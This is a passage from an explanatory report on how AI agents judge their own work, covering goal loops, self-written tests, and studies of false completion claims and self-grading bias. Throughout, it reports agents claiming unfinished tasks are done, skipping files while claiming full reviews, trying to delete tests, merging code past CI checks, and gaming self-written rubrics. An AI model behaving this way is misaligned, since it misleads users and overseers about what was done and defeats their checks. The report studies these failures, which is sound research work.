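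The simplified harness then built a music production program for the browser. *Harness design for long-running application development* breaks down the cost by phase.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hr 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hr 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
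| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hr 50 min | $124.70 |

Finding the faults cost much less than repairing them. The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, while the two later builds, which followed the evaluator's feedback, cost $42.77, about 34%.

Without an evaluator, the project would have ended after the first build, at a cost of about $72. The generator had tested the program and handed it over, but users could not move clips along the timeline, and there were no panels for playing instruments. In the next round, the evaluator found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound from the microphone. A builder that looks only at the screen could easily mistake such a button for a finished feature.

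The evaluator could not hear, so it could check that a button started a drum track but not whether the track was any good. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened found the music poor. Voyager's designers dealt with a similar limit by telling the proposer to avoid tasks that the critic couldn't check. This harness let the planner specify a music program anyway, so the evaluator could not judge part of what the user wanted.

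### Loops that run until the goal is met

A simpler way to keep an agent working is to send it the same prompt again whenever it stops. Developers call this the Ralph Wiggum loop, and Prabaker and Wilson credit it to Geoffrey Huntley, who introduced it in July 2025. In the original version, each pass starts a new session, and the agent takes one task from a plan. The loop needs a stopping rule, and tools differ in who writes that rule and who decides whether the agent has met it.

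Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* describes a plugin that keeps Claude working until it outputs a phrase chosen by the user, such as "DONE", or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The phrase is called the completion promise. If Claude tries to stop earlier, the plugin sends the prompt again in the same session, keeping all the changed files. The *Ralph Wiggum Plugin* documentation explains that the software only compares text, and advises users to rely on the round limit as their main protection. The user writes the condition for finishing in the prompt, but only the working model judges whether it has been met.

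In the goal mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user's text is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. After each turn, Codex compares the goal with evidence such as changed files, test results and benchmark output, and decides whether to continue. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says the model should not mark a goal complete just because it believes the work is probably done. In one example, the goal is to bring a delay below 120 milliseconds while keeping all correctness tests passing, so a drop from 180 to 135 is not enough.

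The same model still does this audit and reports the result. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Goal Mode* that Codex changes a goal's status by sending a structured command to the surrounding software, and that "achieved" means the agent has judged itself successful. The command makes it clear when the model has declared success, but does not show whether the declaration is true.

Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal, and running out of budget does not count as completing it. But OpenAI lets the model start a goal, and suggests asking Codex to draft one from a plain description. It advises the user to review the draft and tighten the success condition before activating the goal. If the user skips this review, the agent judges its own success by a criterion it wrote.

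According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the smaller model behind Claude Code's /goal command returns one of three verdicts on the user's condition. "Not yet met" sends Claude back to work with a short reason as guidance, "met" ends the goal, and "impossible" ends it and records a failure. The third verdict lets the loop end without a false claim of success. If Claude replies for several turns without using any tools, the software returns control to the user.

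Google's Agent Development Kit has the same kind of loop, but VentureBeat reports that developers have to design the stopping logic themselves. The table below lists the two roles for each arrangement in this section, along with Claude Code's option to attach a script.

| Arrangement | Who states the condition | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list of November 2025 | The initializer agent | The agent that built the feature |
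| Rajasekaran's sprint contracts | The generator and the evaluator | The evaluator, by using the application |
| Ralph Loop plugin | The user | The working model, by printing a phrase |
| Codex goal | The user, sometimes from the model's draft | The working model, after an audit |
| Claude Code /goal | The user | A smaller model, from the conversation |
| Claude Code with a script | The user | The user's script |

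In the loops, the user sets the condition, so the agent sets less of its own task than in the Anthropic harnesses. The loops also depend more on the user knowing what to ask for. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes a weekend project whose owner read the specifications properly only after the output turned out badly, and found them "way off base". Comparing the code with those specifications at the end of the loop could not have fixed the problem.

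Anthropic's example of a good condition is that all the tests in a certain folder pass. The second model can correctly confirm this from the results in the conversation. But if the working model wrote those tests, it still decided what counts as success.

### Why a self-written test is weak evidence

A test compares what a program does with what the test's author expects. When one agent writes both the program and the test, the same misunderstanding may affect both. An agent that treats every fourth year as a leap year might also write a test that expects 1900 to be one. That test would pass with the mistake in place and fail once someone corrected the program.

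An agent's code can be wrong because of a slip, where the code fails to do what the agent intended, or a misreading, where the agent intended the wrong thing. In an invented example, an agent builds 100 features, with slips in 20 and misreadings in another 10. Its own tests catch 90% of the slips and none of the misreadings, and it repairs everything they catch. All 100 features now pass its tests, but 12 are still wrong, down from 30. More tests by the same agent could only reduce that to 10, while independent tests that caught 90% of both kinds of error would leave 3. The same pattern holds whenever the agent makes the same mistake in the code and the test.

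The same limit affects mutation testing, a standard way to measure how well a set of tests catches faults. Software makes many copies of a program, introduces a small fault into each, and counts how many copies fail at least one test. In the leap-year example, the tests expect 2024 and 1900 to be leap years and 2022 not to be. Changing the program's divisor from four to two or five, or reversing the comparison, makes at least one test fail. The tests therefore score 100% on these three faults, even though the original program is wrong about 1900. Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes to a program, and it assumes the original program is correct.

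An agent may also test the parts that are easy to test and miss the part that matters. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes a web project in which Claude had written 154 tests, none of which covered the core flow. The count of passing tests was accurate, but it did not show whether the steps users most needed worked. Meiklejohn stopped trusting the tests and had Claude set up a tool that records which parts of the server's code run during them. Such a tool can reveal code that no test runs, but it cannot show whether the tests expect the right results.

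Tests are also of little use if changes can be merged into the main version of the code before the results are in. Many software projects use continuous integration, a service that runs the tests automatically on each proposed change. Meiklejohn noticed that changes were being merged without passing any checks. The project's rules required passing checks, but the tests started only after the merge, so there were no checks to wait for. Claude had written the tests and configured the service, then found a quicker way to merge that bypassed both.

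The agent can also change the tests. *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a developer's account, describes an agent that tried to remove a project's tests, reasoning that missing tests can't fail. The developer decided that blocking edits to test files would do more harm than good, a common problem when an agent's job includes writing and maintaining tests. Instead, the developer added a line to the agent's standing instructions saying that reduced test coverage is worse than a failing test, and the problem did not come back. This is one person's experience, and such an instruction would not stop an agent from keeping a test while weakening what it checks.

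These accounts show that the failures happen but not how often. Measuring how often agents report unfinished work as done requires evidence that the agents did not produce. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows one way to get it. METR gave agents user-set tasks, which were to implement issues from software projects. It spent a few hours refining the instructions, mainly on how the agents should test and submit their work.

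The agents never saw the reference tests that METR used to score them. An agent can't edit a test it doesn't have, or write code just to pass it, so METR considers reward hacking much less likely in this setup. The hidden tests also don't depend on the agent's interpretation of the task, so they can expose a misreading that the agent would build into its own tests.

METR also compared the hidden test scores with reviewers' judgments. For one randomly chosen run per task, reviewers looked for five kinds of failure and judged whether the project could accept the submitted change without substantial extra work. They required more than correct behaviour on test cases, since a change can pass every test and still leave work for the project's maintainers.

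## How often agents report unfinished work as done, and why they overrate it

Hidden tests like METR's let researchers count how often an agent's claim of success is false. Two 2026 studies counted false claims by comparing what agents reported with records the agents did not write. Benchmark designers or researchers set every task in both studies, so applying the rates to tasks that agents set themselves is an inference.

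### Failures that agents call successes

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani used 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent changes bookings, orders or accounts. Software compares the final state of the system with the state the task required. In a typical false completion, an airline agent tells the customer that it has refunded $686 to their card, but the database has no record of the refund.

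Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, looking for phrases such as "successfully" or "unable to process". This gave 616 false completions, 753 honest failures (the agent admitted it could not do the task), and 361 messages too mixed or vague to sort. A person who reviewed 200 of the sorted runs agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

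The last column of this table follows from Advani's counts.

| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False completions, share of failures | False completions, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

Agents falsely claimed success in 36% of failed runs, or 6% of all runs. The first figure shows what agents do once they have failed, and the second shows how often a customer would receive a false report of success. For an agent that keeps a list of completed tasks, the share of false entries matters more. If all 8,146 successful agents also claimed success, then 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or about 7%.

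False completions make up a smaller share of failures in the telecom tasks (3%) than in the airline and retail tasks. Only the agent can change the system in the airline and retail tasks, but in telecom the simulated customer can also check its state. This check may expose a problem before the agent can end the conversation with a false claim. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom is a single domain with only 15 false completions, and it may differ from the others in further ways.

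The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before answering, but in these runs it tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani then looked at AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, which is close to the verdict a self-checking agent gives. The benchmark's own tests showed whether the task was done, so Advani did not need to interpret any wording. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a stated verdict.

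The 75.8% figure depends on which runs Advani counted. Two of the four agent designs in the data always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani left them out as uninformative. The other two stopped without any verdict in 1,042 runs. If those runs count as failures, false completions make up about 49% of all failures.

The share of false entries in the record looks worse. By Advani's counts, the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, which means about 71% of their success verdicts were wrong. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are much older than the models in the tau2-bench runs. These agents failed most of their tasks, and an agent that often fails and usually claims success will record many false completions. The 71% is a poor guide to current models, but it shows how unreliable a record can become when tasks are too hard for the agent.

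### Reviews that skip files

An agent can also report more work than it did without failing any test. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* presents OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks from a team at Tara Research. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of a computing infrastructure, decide whether a payments program is ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, and write a planning brief from a software team's backlog. Each task has between 100 and 519 files. The team kept the files small enough to fit in the context window of every proprietary model it tested, so that those models would not have to skip any for lack of room.

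Twelve models each ran 20 times on every task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent skipped at least one file.

"Touch" is a very lenient measure here. Software recorded everything the agent's tools returned, and a file counted as touched if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file, so a single search result could be enough. The agent saw all the lines unique to a single file in only 19.3% of runs, so a stricter definition of a full review would have failed many more runs.

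Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each agent's final report with the list of files it had touched. In the 774 incomplete runs, 152 agents admitted the work was incomplete, 213 did not mention it, and 409 claimed a full review. The team calls the last two groups misleading, and they make up 80.4% of incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs. The table shows six of the models, each with 100 runs.

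| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but often didn't mention what it had left unfinished. In a loop where the agent judges its own tasks, an omission would probably have the same effect as a false claim, because neither leaves any sign that the task is unfinished. A user might still consider the omission less serious.

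The team had also planted defects in the files, such as a disabled fraud alarm and an incorrect step in a proof. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Most of the difference probably comes from reading less, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned the reader.

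A further experiment with six of the models either required the agent to hand parts of the review to subagents (helper agents that it starts itself) or prohibited this. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, so misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%. However, agents that still missed something were less likely to admit it.

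These rates come from demanding conditions. The team says simpler sets of files did not reliably elicit the behaviour. It also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models, and five tasks cannot represent everything agents do. The study gives strong evidence that current agents misreport long, tedious reviews, but much weaker evidence about short tasks with an obvious end.

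### Rating work in one's own conversation

An agent may wrongly conclude that its work is done because it judges work poorly in general, or because it is lenient towards its own. Rajasekaran observed agents praising their own mediocre work, but either explanation could account for this, since a model that can't recognise a bad web page would praise it no matter who made it. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only whose it appears to be.

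*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of a code patch (a proposed change to a program) when the patch appeared in different places in a conversation. In the baseline, the patch was in the user's message in a new conversation. In the second version, it was in the model's own previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply.

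For one set of patches, Khullar and colleagues used issues from real software projects and ran each project's tests to find out which patches worked. The models rated the patches without seeing the test results. The researchers then calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect rater and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

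| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn of a new conversation | 0.99 | about 1 in 100 |
| Model's own previous turn | 0.92 | about 8 in 100 |
| Same reply as the rating | 0.89 | about 11 in 100 |

The models' ratings rose mainly for faulty patches and less for working ones. An agent that accepts any patch rated above a fixed threshold would therefore accept more faulty patches as finished, without a matching increase in the working patches it accepts.

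The bias also affected judgments of safety. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that encouraged unsafe shortcuts, and kept only the patches in which the model took those shortcuts. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts towards harsher ratings of the model's own actions were five to ten times rarer than shifts towards more lenient ones.

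Telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale whether the baseline prompt named the model itself, another model, or nobody as the author. The large shifts came when the model had actually written the patch and the patch appeared in its own turn. When another model had written the patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as the rater's own. However, some ratings of risky computer actions shifted even though the rating model had not produced the actions.

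Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the safety of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. This fits Advani's observation that the Qwen model's long reasoning often served to justify a claim of success.

These results favour Voyager's critic, which works from a new prompt and so should avoid any leniency that comes from seeing its own earlier turn. A coding agent that builds a feature and then marks it as passing in the same session is in the situation where the researchers found the bias. They tested only short exchanges, though, not long sessions or ones in which software condenses the earlier conversation to save space.

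These results also mean that to find a critic's real error rate, a developer has to test it on attempts by the agent it will judge, in the conversation format where it will be used. A critic might have an AUROC of 0.99 on a fixed set of patches from other sources but only 0.89 or 0.92 on the agent's own work.

### Familiar text and familiar arguments

Starting a new conversation removes the cue that the checker wrote the work, but the checker may still favour text that resembles its own. Researchers call this self-preference. It affects which of several outputs a model prefers, whereas self-attribution bias changes how the model rates one fixed output.

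Khullar and colleagues summarise earlier research on models' preference for their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to its preference for that writing. Wataoka and co-workers traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, including their own. Spiliopoulou and co-workers found that the preference extends to the outputs of related models.

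Some of this preference may be harmless, since a strong model's own answers may be the better ones. However, Chen and co-workers found that the preference caused errors disproportionately when the model was wrong. A second instance of the same model, or a smaller model from the same family, may therefore be a less independent judge than it appears, even with a new prompt. Claude Code's /goal command and Voyager both use this kind of judge, although Voyager's critic never sees the program, so it has little of the solver's text to prefer.

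Familiarity can also affect how a checker reads a proof. The Tara Research team asked a model to sign off on a single proof with a defective step. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the defective step in its report with the condition used in the standard argument. This made the argument valid, but the model didn't mention the change. It also wrote in these reports that every step had a justification, though the defective step was the only one without any.

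Based on the reports, the team suggests that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text, but the team does not claim to have established this. The same could easily happen with code. A model that writes a standard sorting function with one wrong comparison may later read it as the function it meant to write.

The Tara team also suspects that training plays a part. An agent that reports an easy task done has usually done it, so rewarding convincing reports also rewards real work. On a long or tedious task, writing a convincing report takes much less effort than doing the work. If the grader sees only the report, or mostly rewards reports that sound complete, training can favour claiming to have finished the work over doing it. The team did not test this explanation, but notes that OpenAI blamed a similar problem for false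 claims by its o3 model, whose graders had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful.

### Outside judges can be misled too

If the only problem were that agents judge their own work leniently, using a different model as the judge could solve it. Advani tested this by giving the tau2-bench runs to five language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced some of the runs, but the other four models had produced none. The models had to decide whether the agent had completed the task, and the test set contained false completions, real successes and honest failures. Advani tried several prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn.

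Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best AUROC for telling false completions from real successes when Advani removed the agent's closing message, but it was only 0.640, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its AUROC was 0.632 even with the benchmark's full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, so a lack of information about the task does not seem to explain the errors.

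The judges appear to have relied on the agent's tone. Three of them gave runs that ended in confident language average completeness scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. They recognised failures more easily when the agent admitted them, but admitted failures do little harm in a self-checking loop because the agent already records them as failures.

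Advani also reports that judges did poorly on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.537, but on this test set a score near 0.5 is compatible with good judgment as well as bad. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the set had 100 false completions, 100 honest failures and no successful runs. A perfect judge would rule all 200 runs incomplete, and if it were equally confident about each one, it would score exactly 0.5.

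Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 when it saw only the agent's calls to the apps, and 0.274 when it also had the task and a hint that reading data can't complete a task that requires changing it. It was more inclined to mark honest failures incomplete than to mark false completions incomplete. Advani concludes that the judges took a long series of actions as a sign of success. The AppWorld results suggest that false completions look more convincing than other failures, but they don't show how often a judge would accept one as complete.

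The tau2-bench results seem to conflict with the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues found for patches judged in a new conversation. The difference may come partly from the evidence the judge sees. A judge can read a patch for mistakes because the patch is the finished work, but a customer-service conversation is mostly an account of the work, so the judge has to infer what happened in the database. The tasks and models also differ, so neither result shows whether language models are good judges in general.

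Advani found that much simpler software did better than the judges. It counted words and phrases in the runs and learned from labelled examples which ones went with false completions. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen in training. A person who reviewed only the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false completions using the software's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. Half of the runs the software flagged were false alarms, though, and its AUROC fell to just under 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the other way round.

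An agent that sets its own tasks would have trouble using such a detector. Someone has to label the training examples by checking whether each task was done, and the agent's own verdicts can't serve as these labels. The agent may also keep moving to new kinds of tasks, where the detector works less well.

### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe how a model behaved in tests before its release. Two cards from July 2026 report on false claims of completion, but neither gives a rate that can be compared with those from the two studies.

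The automated audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 measures "false completion claims", defined as claiming that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. An AI investigator runs the model through about 1,600 scenarios, twice each, and a judge model scores the results. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 misled users at rates similar to or lower than those of three earlier models, and was much better at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour. The scores combine how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, so they can be used to compare models but do not give the share of tasks falsely reported as done.

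In another test, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a small data-analysis program and a dataset, and planted a flaw, such as missing values, in one of them. Opus 5 pointed out the flaw every time. In OverclaimBench, the same model claimed a full review in 36 of 100 runs when it had not opened every file. These results are compatible because noticing an obvious flaw in a small program takes much less work than reading hundreds of files. The Tara team also quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

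OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. To compare the models, OpenAI had Sol write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, and used another model to label the replies for bad behaviour. OpenAI describes the change as statistically significant, though it used a lenient threshold and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once.

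Despite this improvement in everyday conversations, the three GPT-5.6 models tested on OverclaimBench's difficult reviews still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. Most ChatGPT conversations involve much less work than reviewing hundreds of files, so an agent has fewer opportunities to skip something.

OpenAI lists overclaiming success in coding work among the misbehaviours that are usually of low severity. In one example from inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. When someone challenged it, the model found that the script had assigned the expected answer without calculating it. A checker that looked only for the right number would have passed this work.

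OpenAI also found cases in which the model planned in its private reasoning to disclose that a tool had failed, but then presented unverified work as complete in its final answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases. An agent may therefore be more honest in its reasoning about a task than in the record it leaves.

Evidence from developers' ordinary use is also hard to turn into a rate. The Tara team cites Tang and co-workers' analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes where an agent went against its developer's wishes. This is a share of the problems found, so it does not show how many sessions contained a false report.

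### When the agent chooses the task

Users, benchmark designers or researchers set the tasks behind all these figures. An agent that sets its own tasks differs in several ways, some of which could raise these rates and others lower them.

One difference is that nobody else knows what a self-set task was supposed to achieve. On tau2-bench, software compares the final state with the correct one, and a customer may notice a missing refund. An agent that chooses to improve a program's error messages has no customer, and it may not have decided what would count as an improvement. It can then interpret the task to fit the result. If the low telecom rate comes from the customer's ability to check, removing the customer should make false completions more common.

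The agent may also be more lenient because it chose the task. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated an answer on a multiple-choice test higher once they had selected it. They did not test whether choosing a task makes models rate the result higher, though this is plausible. In a simple agent like that of Nachkov and colleagues, the task, the attempt and the verdict may all appear in the model's own turns, with no user request to compare them with.

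On the other hand, a self-set task can be easier to complete honestly. An agent cannot misunderstand its own request in quite the way it can misunderstand a customer's. It may also avoid tasks beyond its ability, as Voyager's proposer is told to do, and it need not satisfy anyone by claiming success. If overclaiming comes partly from training models to please a reader, an agent might overclaim less in a private record, though this is speculative because it could also carry the habit over.

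When agents failed tasks on AppWorld, they falsely claimed success 88.2% of the time on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. An agent that prefers easy tasks doesn't necessarily have a less reliable record, though, because agents usually fail less often on easy tasks, and this can outweigh the higher rate of false claims among their failures.

Suppose an agent fails 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and reports 88% of its easy failures and 70% of its hard ones as successes. Out of 100 easy tasks, it completes 90 and wrongly records about 9 more as done, so about 9% of the entries in its record of completed tasks are false. Out of 100 hard tasks, it completes 50 and wrongly records 35 more, so about 41% are false. Its record is more accurate for easy tasks, even though it misreports a larger share of those failures, because it fails fewer of them. The failure rates are invented,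 but the example shows why the share of failures an agent reports as successes cannot alone predict how accurate its record of self-set tasks is.

The type of task could matter as much as its difficulty. False success made up 94.5% of failures in AppWorld's Spotify tasks, which mostly involve reading information, and 65.2% in its Amazon tasks, which require actions such as placing an order. Advani suggests that a failure is harder to hide when the task has to change something. If so, an agent that sets itself many tasks such as "learn about" or "review" would be at greater risk of false success than one that sets itself tasks such as "craft an iron pickaxe".

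To measure directly how often agents report their own unfinished tasks as done, researchers would let the agent propose the tasks and fix the criterion for each before the agent attempted it. Someone other than the agent would then judge the result without seeing the agent's verdict. Smyth and Suglia's manual review of VoyagerVision's passes comes close, but they chose the five structures themselves. Researchers would also need to report how many tasks the agent attempted, how many it failed and how many it recorded as done, so that others could calculate the different rates.

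Tasks that the agent described vaguely would be the hardest to judge. If an agent sets out to catch five fish safely and returns with five fish after nearly drowning, two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it succeeded. Researchers could ask the agent for a precise criterion in advance, but this would change the behaviour they want to measure, because an agent that defines success before starting has less room to redefine it afterwards.

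## How choosing the task and the test changes what pays

An agent that sets its own tasks could judge its work perfectly and still keep a misleading record of its successes, because it also decides what it has to succeed at. When someone else sets and checks the work, an honest agent can raise its pass rate only by doing the work better. An agent that sets and grades its own tasks can also pick an easier task, settle for a looser criterion, or mark a failed attempt as a pass.

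### What each choice does to the record

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to add a search function to a website. The function is worth 10 units to the user, and the agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, so an attempt delivers 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average. If the agent can choose its own task, it corrects a spelling mistake on the site instead, which is worth 1 unit and succeeds 95% of the time, so an attempt delivers 0.95 units on average. The pass rate roughly triples and the value delivered falls by about two thirds, even though the agent judges every attempt correctly.

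With a looser criterion, the agent still works on the search function but counts it as done if it can find single words. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts meet this criterion, including the 30 that do everything the user wanted. Suppose also that a single-word search is useless to the user. A lenient marker keeps the user's criterion but passes half of the 70 attempts that fail it.

| What the agent does | Passes in 100 attempts | Value delivered | False completions |
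|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the assigned task and marks it correctly | 30 | 300 | 0 |
| Picks an easy task | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Picks a loose criterion | 80 | 300 | 0 by its own criterion, 50 by the user's |
| Marks leniently | 65 | 300 | 35 |

The value stays at 300 under the loose criterion only because the example assumes the attempts don't change. In practice, an agent would probably stop once it met the loose criterion, and so build fewer complete search functions.

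An auditor who reran the checks would find the lenient marker's 35 false passes but would not notice that the loose criterion was a problem, because every verdict agrees with what the agent wrote down. To notice that, the auditor would have to compare the criterion with the user's request, and a fully self-set task has no such request. For the easy task, the auditor would have to ask whether it was worth doing.

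Sometimes the easy task is the right choice. The example assumes that both tasks take equally long, but if the agent could correct ten spelling mistakes in the time it takes to attempt one search function, it would deliver 9.5 units instead of 3. Easier tasks can also be useful practice for an agent like Voyager. But a pass rate favours the easy task whether or not it is the right choice. Weighting each pass by its value would help only if someone other than the agent set the values, since the agent could otherwise overstate them.

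### What models choose when they have a choice

Some evidence suggests that language models lean towards easy goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares models with people in a game where players choose on each trial which potion to try to make. Some potions need two ingredients and others need four. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B consistently picked the two-ingredient potions more often than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro picked them about as often as people did.

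Most of the models also tended to choose the same potion again or the first one on the menu. A potion's position on the menu has nothing to do with learning, so some of these choices look like habits rather than attempts to score well. The preference for simple goals may be partly a habit too. The models chose from a fixed menu, whereas an agent like Voyager invents its own tasks and could choose much easier or harder ones.

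*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tendency to avoid tedious work. Models usually chose the shorter of two versions of a tedious task, but did so less often when the task was creative. Across 20 models, this difference grew with general capability. If the pattern carries over to self-set tasks, a capable agent would tend not to assign itself a review of 500 files. It would then avoid the kind of task in which the Tara Research team found so many false reports, but the files would go unreviewed.

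The choice of criterion offers similar shortcuts. Many training methods score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. If criterion i has weight w_i and the model meets it with probability p_i, the expected score is the sum of w_i × p_i. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under this rule, meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the score however hard it is to meet. In a medical answer, a reminder to drink water can add as much as a correct decision about how urgently the patient needs care. The model can give the reminder almost every time, but the decision requires clinical reasoning that it doesn't reliably have. A model that maximises its score therefore has no reason to work on the decision first.

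The paper tests this incentive by altering answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the score changes, without training a model. Naming a specific item without analysing it scored well. Recommending an unwarranted, high-risk test did not lower the score, because no criterion forbade it. Someone else wrote these rubrics, but a model that writes its own can leave out the difficult criterion instead of just neglecting it.

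Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) anticipated this problem in *Think-with-Rubrics*. They trained a small model to write a rubric for each user instruction before answering it, and had a separate model mark the answer against the rubric. To discourage the small model from writing only a few trivial criteria, they added a reward for the number of criteria, which is highest at ten and falls to zero at five or fifteen. This reward does not depend on the criteria's difficulty, so ten trivial ones would earn it in full.

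Yu and colleagues then compared a model trained to satisfy its own rubrics with one trained to satisfy rubrics from a dataset. The two did about equally well on three tests of following instructions, averaging 57.2 and 56.8. But the first model's rubrics got worse. When another model used the rubrics to judge answers, it judged 68.1% correctly with the first model's rubrics and 74.6% with the second's, compared with 71.7% using rubrics written before either kind of training.

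The model trained on its own rubrics does not seem to have learned to write easy ones, though. If it had, its answers should have satisfied its own rubrics much more often than the other model's answers satisfied theirs. On the two tests where Yu and colleagues measured this, the first model scored 69.0 and 75.5, and the other scored 68.7 and 75.1. The training lasted only about 90 steps, which may have been too short for the model to learn to write easy rubrics, and the model could not influence the marking. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a longer process, in which each round's model writes the rubrics for the next. Results were best after two or three rounds, after which the gains from superficial scoring compounded while the real quality of the work fell.

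The tasks in these rubric studies came from users or datasets. The agent in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets some of its own tasks by splitting a task into subtasks and delegating them to copies of itself. Before a copy starts, the parent agent writes weighted criteria for the subtask and can't change them later. This prevents the parent from fitting the criteria to the result, though it could still write loose criteria in advance.

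Lyu and colleagues trained an agent to write rubrics by rewarding criteria that ranked its successful attempts at a subtask above its failed ones. The agent attempted the same subtask several times, and a program or an outside judge decided which attempts had succeeded. A trivial criterion does poorly under this rule because every attempt meets it, so it can't separate successes from failures. They chose not to train the rubric writing on the reward for the overall task. They reasoned that the same weights write the criteria and do the work, so the two could adapt to each other and raise the scores without improving the work.

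In a text-based game about coordinating several agents, this training raised the success rate from 51.1% to 60.3%. Lyu and colleagues still list gaming the criteria as an open problem, since the same model writes and applies them. They also don't know how well the method would work with fewer or less reliable outside verdicts.

### When the agent's grade is its reward

A model gains most directly from marking itself leniently when the grade is also the reward that trains it. Africa and Ting (2026) analyse this case mathematically and then test it in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means raising the score by controlling the measurement instead of doing the task. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which rats kept stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes instead of seeking food.

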